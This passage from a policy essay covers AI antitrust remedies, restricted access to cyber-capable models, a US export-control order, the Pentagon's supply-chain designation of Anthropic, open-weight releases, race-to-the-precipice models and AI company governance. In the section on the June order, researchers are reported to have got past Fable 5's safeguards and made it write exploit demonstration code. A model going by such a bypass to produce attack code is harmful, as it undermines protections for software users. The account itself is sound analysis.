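It is too early to measure any effect. In May 2026, Mehta declined to suspend the data sharing while Google appeals (Hoodline, *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing*, 2026). But by 30 October he was worried that the remedies were still not ready (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The appeals court could hear both sides as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

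Data sharing would probably do less for AI than for search. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that user data matters little now that developers improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. A duty to license models would help latecomers more, but it would also cost developers more revenue. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month for six months, until rivals match it. If the developer had to license it on the day of release, it could lose most of the $1.2 billion that made the investment worthwhile. Delaying the duty by a year would prevent almost all of that loss, but by then rivals would already have models that were just as good.

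### Interoperability and portable agents

Portability rules would let people take what a personal agent has learned about them to a competitor, and interoperability rules would make phones, apps and websites accept any agent the user chose.

Bell's history suggests how a company might resist opening its system to rivals. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that customers could attach other makers' devices to the telephone network. Bell then required those customers to rent a connecting device from it to protect the network, and the commission took most of the next decade to replace that requirement with technical standards. The owner of a phone operating system could likewise cite security to slow down rival AI agents, and some of its concerns would be genuine.

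The most detailed recent order covers online advertising, where another judge, Leonie Brinkema, had found that Google illegally tied its advertising exchange to its software for publishers. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell the exchange, calling a break-up "neither realistic nor needed". Her order, described in the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, instead requires Google to connect its exchange to rival software on equal terms and let publishers take their data elsewhere. A monitor with access to Google's staff and source code will check compliance for six years.

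In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that two judges have found that Google broke the law but have left it with the means to do so again. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. The order may also have come too late. Traditional display advertising, the market it mostly covers, fell from over 40 per cent of Google's advertising impressions in 2019 to 11 per cent in 2025, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun to sell advertising inside ChatGPT and has stopped approving advertisements there for some competing products.

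Europe's Digital Markets Act goes further on phones by requiring the owner of a dominant operating system to let rivals use the same features as its own services. But Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that Google has weakened similar duties in Europe by choosing how to comply with them. It argues that the American search order is better because an expert committee and the plaintiffs oversee it. The need for such supervision is a major drawback of these rules, as is the security risk of letting more software into people's accounts.

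### Equal access, or separation

An equal-access duty would require chip makers and cloud companies to serve all AI developers on the same terms. It would stop a supplier from favouring its own models or the developers it part-owns, but the supplier would still have an incentive to favour them.

Suppose a cloud company earns $10 when it rents chips to an outside developer to serve a customer, and $30 when that customer uses the cloud company's own model instead. Even if a rule requires it to rent out the chips, it gains $20 whenever slow service drives a customer from the outside developer to its own model, and regulators have to catch every such case. If the company could not own a model or a share in a developer, it would have no reason to provide poor service. This is why the 1984 settlement combined equal access with a break-up.

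Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, wants American authorities to make the cloud companies unwind their stakes in AI developers. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion when OpenAI restructured, and can use OpenAI's technology until 2032. The Federal Trade Commission's staff described the risks of such deals in January 2025, and the agency is reportedly examining Microsoft's cloud and AI practices, but it is still a long way from issuing an order. In Europe, since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud providers to make it easier for customers to leave, but it doesn't set rules for how they share out scarce chips.

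The main expense of equal access would be enforcing it, and regulators would have to decide who gets chips first in a shortage. Separation would need less supervision but could cut developers off from the investors who kept them in business. A split would be hardest for Google, which designs chips, rents out computing and trains models. Its engineers can design each part to work with the others, and separating them would lose some of that benefit.

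The two Google rulings also show how reluctant American courts are to order a break-up. The government has to prove a strong causal link between a company's illegal conduct and its monopoly, and a company that grew mostly by lawful means can keep what it built. The cloud companies' shareholdings may be easier to challenge, because merger law prohibits acquisitions that are likely to reduce competition and doesn't require proof of a monopoly.

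### Regulating AI like a utility

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed treating AI more like railways or electricity, with public control over prices and terms of service. The case for this is based on the cost of training. If eight developers each spend $1 billion on similar models, using one regulated developer instead could save $7 billion, and the regulator could stop that developer from overcharging.

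Goldstein and Salib reply that the duplication is worth the expense. Nobody knows which research ideas will work, so many companies have to make expensive bets, and a regulator that set standards for one approved supplier would end that search. They also argue that competitors can produce a model nearly as good as the leader's about six months later for a fraction of the cost, so high profits at the frontier do not last. Even if AI became a natural monopoly, they would advise governments to do nothing at first.

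Their argument against price regulation is strong while developers are improving models and cutting prices this quickly. It is weaker against the other remedies, because their analysis deliberately leaves out chips, cloud computing and ownership links between the layers of the industry. They acknowledge that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the market for models. The Bell case suggests that these omissions matter, since Bell's rivals could match its technology and still could not sell telephones.

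Bell is also a warning about utility regulation. Regulators held down the price of local calls, which gave Bell a reason to seek higher profits in equipment and long-distance service by shutting out competitors. Baxter thought regulation created incentives to monopolise that ordinary companies did not have. An AI company with regulated prices might similarly favour its own agents or business software.

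### Publicly owned computing

Governments can also reduce dependence on private suppliers by providing computing power themselves. In 2024, the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public and donated machines. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The European Union's call for seven large computing centres is more ambitious.

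At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion a year would rent about 57,000 chips around the clock. If used only for training, they could complete seven runs of 10²⁶ operations each year. That run size is roughly the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The $1 billion is about 0.15 per cent of what the five largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run developer would succeed, because private investors already supply enormous sums and AI developers are all competing for the same few researchers.

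Public computing is more promising for work that has no paying customer. Universities could use it to test commercial models or develop defences, and could publish methods that companies would keep secret. But officials would decide who gets time on the machines, so a government could punish researchers who criticised it by turning them away.

### Does wider access spread danger?

In the 1950s the Department of Defense wanted to keep Bell whole because it needed a strong supplier. With AI, the main security objection to such remedies is that they may help attackers as well as competitors. A company that obtains a capable model under a compulsory licence may guard it badly, sell it to the wrong customer or remove its safeguards. If 20 licensees each had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing the model's parameters to thieves, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about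 one in three.

The objection applies to some remedies more than others. Selling Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would not give anyone else a model, and a portable agent needs its owner's data, not the parameters of a rival's model. Equal access to chips would make it easier for more companies to train powerful models, but a supplier could still refuse customers who failed a published security test. The objection is strongest against compulsory licensing, because nobody can take back a copy of a model.

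However, a developer could license a model without handing over a copy. It could keep the model on its own servers, let approved competitors use it there, and cut off anyone who misused it. The Google search order already limits access in this way to some extent, since only qualified competitors can get the data and a technical committee can recommend security standards. That committee has also advised that AI companies can receive Google's results while Google blocks "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on search results (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Such a block protects Google's investment more than public safety, but it suggests that a court can attach technical limits to a duty to share.

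Regulators could also limit the licensing duty to older models, much as the 1956 decree made only Bell's existing patents free. The delay would give defenders time to use a model first, such as by finding and patching software flaws. But a year-old model can still be dangerous if hospitals have not installed the patches or if it can help someone make a pathogen. The delay also makes the licence less valuable to competitors, as in the example of the $1 billion model.

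Vetting can also harm competition. If the leading developer chooses who qualifies, it can exclude its most threatening rivals by calling them unsafe. A public body would have less reason to do that, but it would then have the power to decide who may compete in AI.

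## Access to the strongest models: company gatekeeping, a government order and open weights

Companies and governments spent much of 2026 deciding who could use AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic at first let only a small group of organisations use its strongest model. In June the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users' access to two newer models. Other developers published their models' weights for anyone to download.

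### How Anthropic chose the first defenders

By April 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic offered the model to members of Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. It named eleven outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

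Members could scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, an average of about $2 million for each of the first members. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. A dollar of credit may cost Anthropic much less than a donated dollar, because the company only has to supply the computing.

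In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A Financial Times report, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), said NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them. Keeping the names secret may make members less of a target, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether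 Anthropic followed its own criteria.

The rule is sensible, since repairing code that 100 million people rely on does more good than repairing one town's water system, but it leaves the town waiting. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so its 200 or so members were at most about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so members got a head start. Suppose a member and an outsider each have 100 flaws in software they wrote themselves, and the member fixes a fifth of its remaining flaws every month. If attackers get a similar model after six months, the member has 26 flaws left and the outsider still has 100. Outsiders also benefit when members find flaws in open-source code, but only once maintainers fix them. Most of the flaws Anthropic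 reported were still unfixed in November.

### From a closed list to an application form

In August Anthropic began to let customers benefit from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without instructing the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run the model in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert. Customers have much less opportunity to misuse a model they cannot instruct.

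In October the company opened direct access to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
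| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members moved to the highest tier, where Anthropic and the US government review applications together. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, six months after the first members got access, and they have to show a government identity document. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. DNA companies check their customers similarly, and both sets of checks are hardest on newcomers.

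A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI took a different approach, arguing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and said it was opening its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same name, notes that individuals prove who they are with a photo of a government identity document.

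By May OpenAI's scheme had three levels, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anybody could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was more willing to carry out attacks in authorised tests but was not meant to be much more capable. So OpenAI was mostly deciding who got fewer refusals, while Anthropic had decided who could use its strongest model at all. The difference was smaller at the top level, where OpenAI also chose which vendors and researchers got its most permissive model.

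An identity check confirms who someone is but shows little about what they intend. If 5,000 people pass it and one in 1,000 intends harm, five attackers get a better tool. But the company knows who they are and can watch for misuse. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it retain their data for this purpose, so security teams have to trust it with records of their own systems' weaknesses.

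Anthropic and OpenAI gain a good deal from controlling access to their strongest models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), which adds that selective access lets both companies earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it. Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets, because it sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, and this invites an antitrust objection. It does not seem to have used its position to keep prices up. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

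Applicants have little protection against a bad decision. Anyone Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. It can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for large security projects like Glasswing.

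### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards that blocked many security tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing members. On 12 June the company received a US export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

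Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone but kept its older models available. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

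The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. They got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also reports that the government's testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

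The government lifted the restrictions in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Bove describes as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it removed the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised to give government testers early access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

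There is a case for shutting a model down before investigating, because a company is a poor judge of its own product and attackers may need only hours to exploit a bypass. Suppose the shutdown cost users and Anthropic $20 million a day, and leaving a seriously compromised model running would do $1 billion of damage a day. A shutdown would then be worthwhile if the chance that the bypass was serious exceeded 2 per cent. Officials could reasonably have thought it did on the first evening. Keeping the model offline became much harder to justify once tests had shown that older models could do the same things.

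Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The June order took effect at once, and the two sides settled it by negotiation, so no court decided whether it was justified. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. A firm in that position will often accept terms it might have defeated in court.

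OpenAI also had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wide release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The article warns that such reviews could lead to regulatory capture, with only a few models getting through, and that other countries now have a strong reason to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. A European bank deciding whether to depend on an American model, for example, now has to consider that the US government might cut off access at short notice.

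### The Pentagon's designation

While the Commerce Department wanted tighter limits on Anthropic's models, the Pentagon was in court because it wanted looser ones. Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful use", and in early March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a supply-chain risk. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), this gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it.

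The Pentagon reasonably wants tools that their maker cannot cause to fail in wartime. It could have achieved much of this by cancelling the contract and buying from another supplier. The designation went further because it also affected Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the narrower law, which covers risks from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith is not an adversary. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) notes that she found the Pentagon's fear of sabotage hard to believe, since the department had kept pursuing work with the company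 after the designation.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, though on their reading its motives did not matter.

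The two rulings disagree mainly about retaliation. They apply laws that define a risk differently, and the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's reading of the law in her case. But the appeals court found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public views, had caused the ban. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover ordinary software companies, since anyone who can send out an update can change how a product works.

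Anthropic complains that it was not given the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's petition, which quotes the court's majority as finding that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is a weak defence of skipping a hearing, because any official who has already made up his mind could say the same. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon later reviewed the designation and upheld it in June, but the Pentagon was reviewing its own decision.

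The law gives an excluded company 60 days to ask the appeals court for a review (Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic did so in five. The court then refused to suspend the designation during the case, reasoning that the harm was a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, which it weighed against the needs of a military at war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court gave its judgment 29 weeks after the designation. An AI model stays at the frontier for only a few months, so the product in dispute may be obsolete by then. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

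### When weights are public

Publishing a model's weights can be good business, even though the developer gives up most of the income from selling access. Suppose a cloud company could earn $50 million a year by selling access to a model. If it publishes the weights instead and makes $60 million a year in profit from customers who rent its machines to run the model, it is better off. A newcomer with few customers has even less to lose. Publishing the weights brings it users and outside help with improvements, and reduces what the leading companies can charge.

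National rivalry is another motive for releasing weights. Amazon pitched its Ergo model as an American alternative to Chinese ones when it released the weights on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But a developer whose model is good enough to sell has a reason to withhold the weights. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without publishing them.

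In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest models on sale, and probably further behind those that laboratories had not released. The gap varies with the task. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, though Ergo cost a tenth as much. The leading open-weight model in early December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

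Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from that model's training data before it published the weights on 4 November. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its general coding skill, which no developer wants to remove. Removing the material also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks too.

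Even when a powerful model's weights are public, most people cannot run it on a large scale. Kryś and colleagues point out that doing so takes specialised chips, which mostly sit in big data centres and cost more than most people can afford. Governments can still intervene at those data centres, though this would do more to stop a criminal group running thousands of copies than to stop one patient attacker with a few rented machines. Networks that spread the work across many owners' computers could eventually remove even that means of control.

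Governments can also restrict who uses a published model. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, describe federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign that the US government is relying more on supply-chain powers. These powers constrain agencies and their contractors, who want to keep their contracts, but they can't stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights from using the model.

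The strongest controls therefore have to come before release. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, app or programming interface. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

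The American order in June cut foreigners off from a model that never left Anthropic's control. China's draft instead controls copies, which nobody can take back, so it makes more sense for safety. How much it restrains open-weight releases will depend on how easy the simpler licence is to get. If officials grant it automatically, little would change, but a strict licence would give Beijing power over much of the world's supply of open models.

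### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who controls access can make two mistakes, letting in an attacker or keeping out a defender.

| Question | A company decides | A government decides | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly can defenders start? | At once if chosen, months later if not | Only when officials allow it | All at once, but with a somewhat weaker model |
| How easy is misuse? | Hard, and the company can watch users | Hard, unless similar models are available elsewhere | Easier, and nobody can watch every user |
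| Who can overrule a bad decision? | Mostly the company itself | Courts, often after many months | Nobody, once the weights are out |
| How quickly can access end? | Within hours | Within hours, if the model is hosted | Never |
| Who gains market power? | The developer and its chosen customers | Firms that can satisfy officials | Owners of chips, at the expense of model sellers |

When a model's weights are public, any defender with the chips to run it can use it, but no one can cut off an attacker who has downloaded it. The owner of a hosted model can cut off an attacker within hours, but a small hospital that should have access may wait months without anyone noticing the mistake. Whether it is worse to let attackers in or keep defenders out depends on how much the model adds to what attackers already have. If it adds a lot, restricting access is worth the harm to defenders. Once a similar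 model is freely available, the restriction mostly burdens people who obey it.

That suggests restrictions on hacking ability should expire unless someone can show that they still keep something from attackers. If open-weight models are six months behind, selective access can do much good for only about six months, and a company should use that time to give access to as many defenders as it can vet. The case for a longer delay is stronger where defence is slow or may not work, as with a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

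Advocates of strong central governance would want a public authority to make these decisions before any release. Supporters of dispersed defence would answer that the same authority could shut out its critics, and would cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that the risk is real. Supporters of open markets would point to OpenAI's broader scheme and Anthropic's falling prices as evidence that competition widens access without a government order. Anti-monopoly writers would still want someone other than the seller to judge who qualifies.

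An independent appeals body could meet part of each concern. It could hear complaints from applicants whom a company had rejected and from companies that a government had shut down. It would apply published criteria and have security clearance to see the evidence. It would also have to decide quickly. Anthropic aims to decide its simplest applications in two days, so a one-week limit for urgent appeals does not seem impossible. In June, that limit would have produced a ruling before the government restored access to anyone.

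## Self-restraint by AI companies: control structures, pacing proposals and antitrust law

An appeals body could review who may use an existing model, but it would have no say over how fast companies build the next one. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI developers said publicly that the industry should slow down. Whether any of them can slow down depends largely on what a company loses by doing so when its rivals don't.

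### Why teams in a race cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose ability minus safety is highest wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

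A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The two effects balance when

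*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *e* and μ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

When teams know one another's abilities, a close rival pushes the leader to reduce safety. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of success instead of none. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3. With a lead of 0.6, it could choose 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*.

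Knowing more can therefore make a race more dangerous. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra rivals can also make the race safer. When each team knows only its own ability, the weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams. When ability matters far more than risk-taking (*e* = 0.5, μ = 5), the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

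### Which assumptions matter most

The model has one race and one winner. In the AI industry, the lead changes every few months and the runner-up still has customers, so *e* is probably well below 1 between companies. It may be higher between governments. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and anyone who believes that will find it very hard to let a rival go first.

In the model, a team also gains nothing from safety except a better chance of avoiding disaster. Amodei argues that safety helps with recruitment too. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which makes the other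 companies hurry too.

The teams cannot make agreements either, though they would gain from one. With two teams and *e* and μ equal to 1, each has a 25 per cent chance of building a successful AI. If both promised complete safety, that would rise to 50 per cent. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.8 would have a 54 per cent chance and leave the other with 32 per cent. Each team therefore needs a way to check on the other. Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy about ability, which lowers the danger in their model, can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

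In a newer model, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the value of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes its four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its chips does not stop it. This suggests that sharing evidence of accidents with a rival could do more for safety than export controls.

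### Who can hold Anthropic back

A company that wants to give up part of its lead may have to resist its investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference this makes with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have had to sell even if they distrusted him, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

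Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public goes much further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. It lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's.

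The founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, judging by the figures in the filing. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company between them but still 50.1 per cent of the vote. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, hold mostly non-voting shares.

The other controlling body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company's success. It has five seats, one of which was vacant in October. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or veto a model. It acts by choosing directors, and according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it can appoint and remove a majority of the board.

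That overstates the trust's power. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the other shareholders, mostly controlled by the founders' majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust elected four directors outright before the listing. The new rules therefore weakened the trust just before the company faced public investors.

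The trust's known actions have mostly been appointments. It chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, as a director in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). When another of its directors resigned in May 2026, the trust left the seat empty for at least four months and so gave up its majority on the board. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

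Outsiders also struggle to tell how secure the trust is. Its share never expires, and before the listing nobody could convert it into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But the trust's governing agreement was still secret in early October, and loops suspects that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

These arrangements protect Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to move faster. They offer much less protection if the founders want to move faster, because the trust would have to replace directors and could not replace a majority on its own. Voting rights also don't release the company from its contracts. A headline on the page of NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 as $16 billion and its cloud liabilities as $750 billion. The liabilities equal more than 20 years of sales at that rate. Sales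 are growing quickly, but Anthropic needs them to keep growing to meet those liabilities.

Anthropic has also made some of its promises conditional on what its rivals do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha 2026) notes that the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold. The race model shows why a company would want this exception, but if every developer had one, the least careful would set the standard for all of them.

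### What the OpenAI Foundation can stop

OpenAI's controlling non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has stronger formal powers over safety. The company restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company. It kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

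The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop it from releasing a model, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot sit on the board. OpenAI must also notify the two attorneys general before making major changes to these arrangements. This gives them some chance to object, whereas no public official has a comparable role at Anthropic.

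Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. This is a weakness, because directors who have approved a release for the company may be reluctant to stop it when acting for the Foundation.

The most famous use of such power came in November 2023, when the board of the OpenAI non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, other investors and staff with valuable shares pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its investors' money and its employees.

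Anthropic's general counsel spent that weekend telling clients and investors that the same thing could not happen at his company. This was more reassuring to customers who feared chaos than to people who wanted an independent body to be able to stop a reckless chief executive.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

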